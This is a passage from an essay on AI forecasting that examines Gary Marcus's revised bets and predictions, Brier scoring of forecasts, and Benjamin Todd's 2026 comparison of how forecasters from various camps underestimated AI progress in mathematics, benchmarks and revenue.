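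Marcus has also revised the terms, though he labels the changes. In June 2024 he added a requirement to the 2022 offer that a single system achieve three of the five feats. This made it harder for AI to win, although the letter had always been about general intelligence. In the bet with Brundage, one revision set The New York Times as the standard for obituaries. Another made the proof task easier by limiting it to proofs that build on existing formal libraries or need only a limited amount of extra reading, with the limit still to be announced.

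The revised proof task requires success on all 20 papers. A system that formalizes 95% of such papers would pass only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), and one that formalizes 99% would pass 82%. So the judges could fail a system that most mathematicians would find extremely useful.

People also easily remember correct predictions and forget wrong ones. In 2024 Marcus wrote that nearly all his predictions since 2001 had held true, but he gave no checkable list. In one post, he reminds readers that he predicted in 2024 that AI methods relying on automatic checking would help mathematics more than other fields, which has held up well so far. He doesn't mention the "pure fantasy" remark there or in his October post on OpenAI's papers, *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (Marcus, 2026). He was more careful in the October post, writing that the new system could be a real step toward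 AGI or could have no use outside mathematics.

These predictions would be easier to score if they included probabilities. The Brier score squares the difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If the event happens, a prediction of "never" (0%) scores 1, while a forecast of 25% scores 0.56. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) lists two tasks in each of five categories, one that it gives AI an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one that it gives a 20% chance. With enough forecasts like these, anyone can check whether the 80% predictions come true about 80% of the time.

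### The optimists and everyone else

Benjamin Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, scored forecasters from all camps in October 2026. He found that almost everyone, including himself, had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The table combines some of his examples with forecasts from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* and Musk's guess.

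| Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, median | AI solves a major open mathematics problem around 2054 | 2026 |
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Superforecasters | $90 billion in combined annualized revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress | $38 billion in annualized revenue for the largest AI company in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
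| Survey collected by Epoch AI, median | 40% on FrontierMath in 2025 | 40.7% |
| Survey collected by Epoch AI, median | 62% on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, in 2025 | 82% |
| Musk | AI smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025 | Did not happen |

The 2025 survey's median forecasts were close on most of the tests. Part of the later error arose because progress had sped up in 2024. Todd says it wasn't clear in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one.

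*AI 2027* underestimated revenue, but events overall have moved only 70% to 90% as fast as in its scenario. The most extreme optimists did worse. Musk now expects AI to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus is right to complain that news outlets often report such forecasts without mentioning the earlier misses.

Todd's comparison mostly uses benchmarks and revenue, which are easy to count. Skeptics can accept that scores rose faster than expected and still think benchmarks overstate ability. Revenue is harder to dismiss because customers are paying for AI products, but it doesn't measure how well they work. Most forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees there haven't been any.

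People who weren't skeptics also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem of that kind by December 2027, and more than 1,000 published AI researchers had predicted it was decades away. Marcus's mistake was to go further and dismiss it as fantasy.
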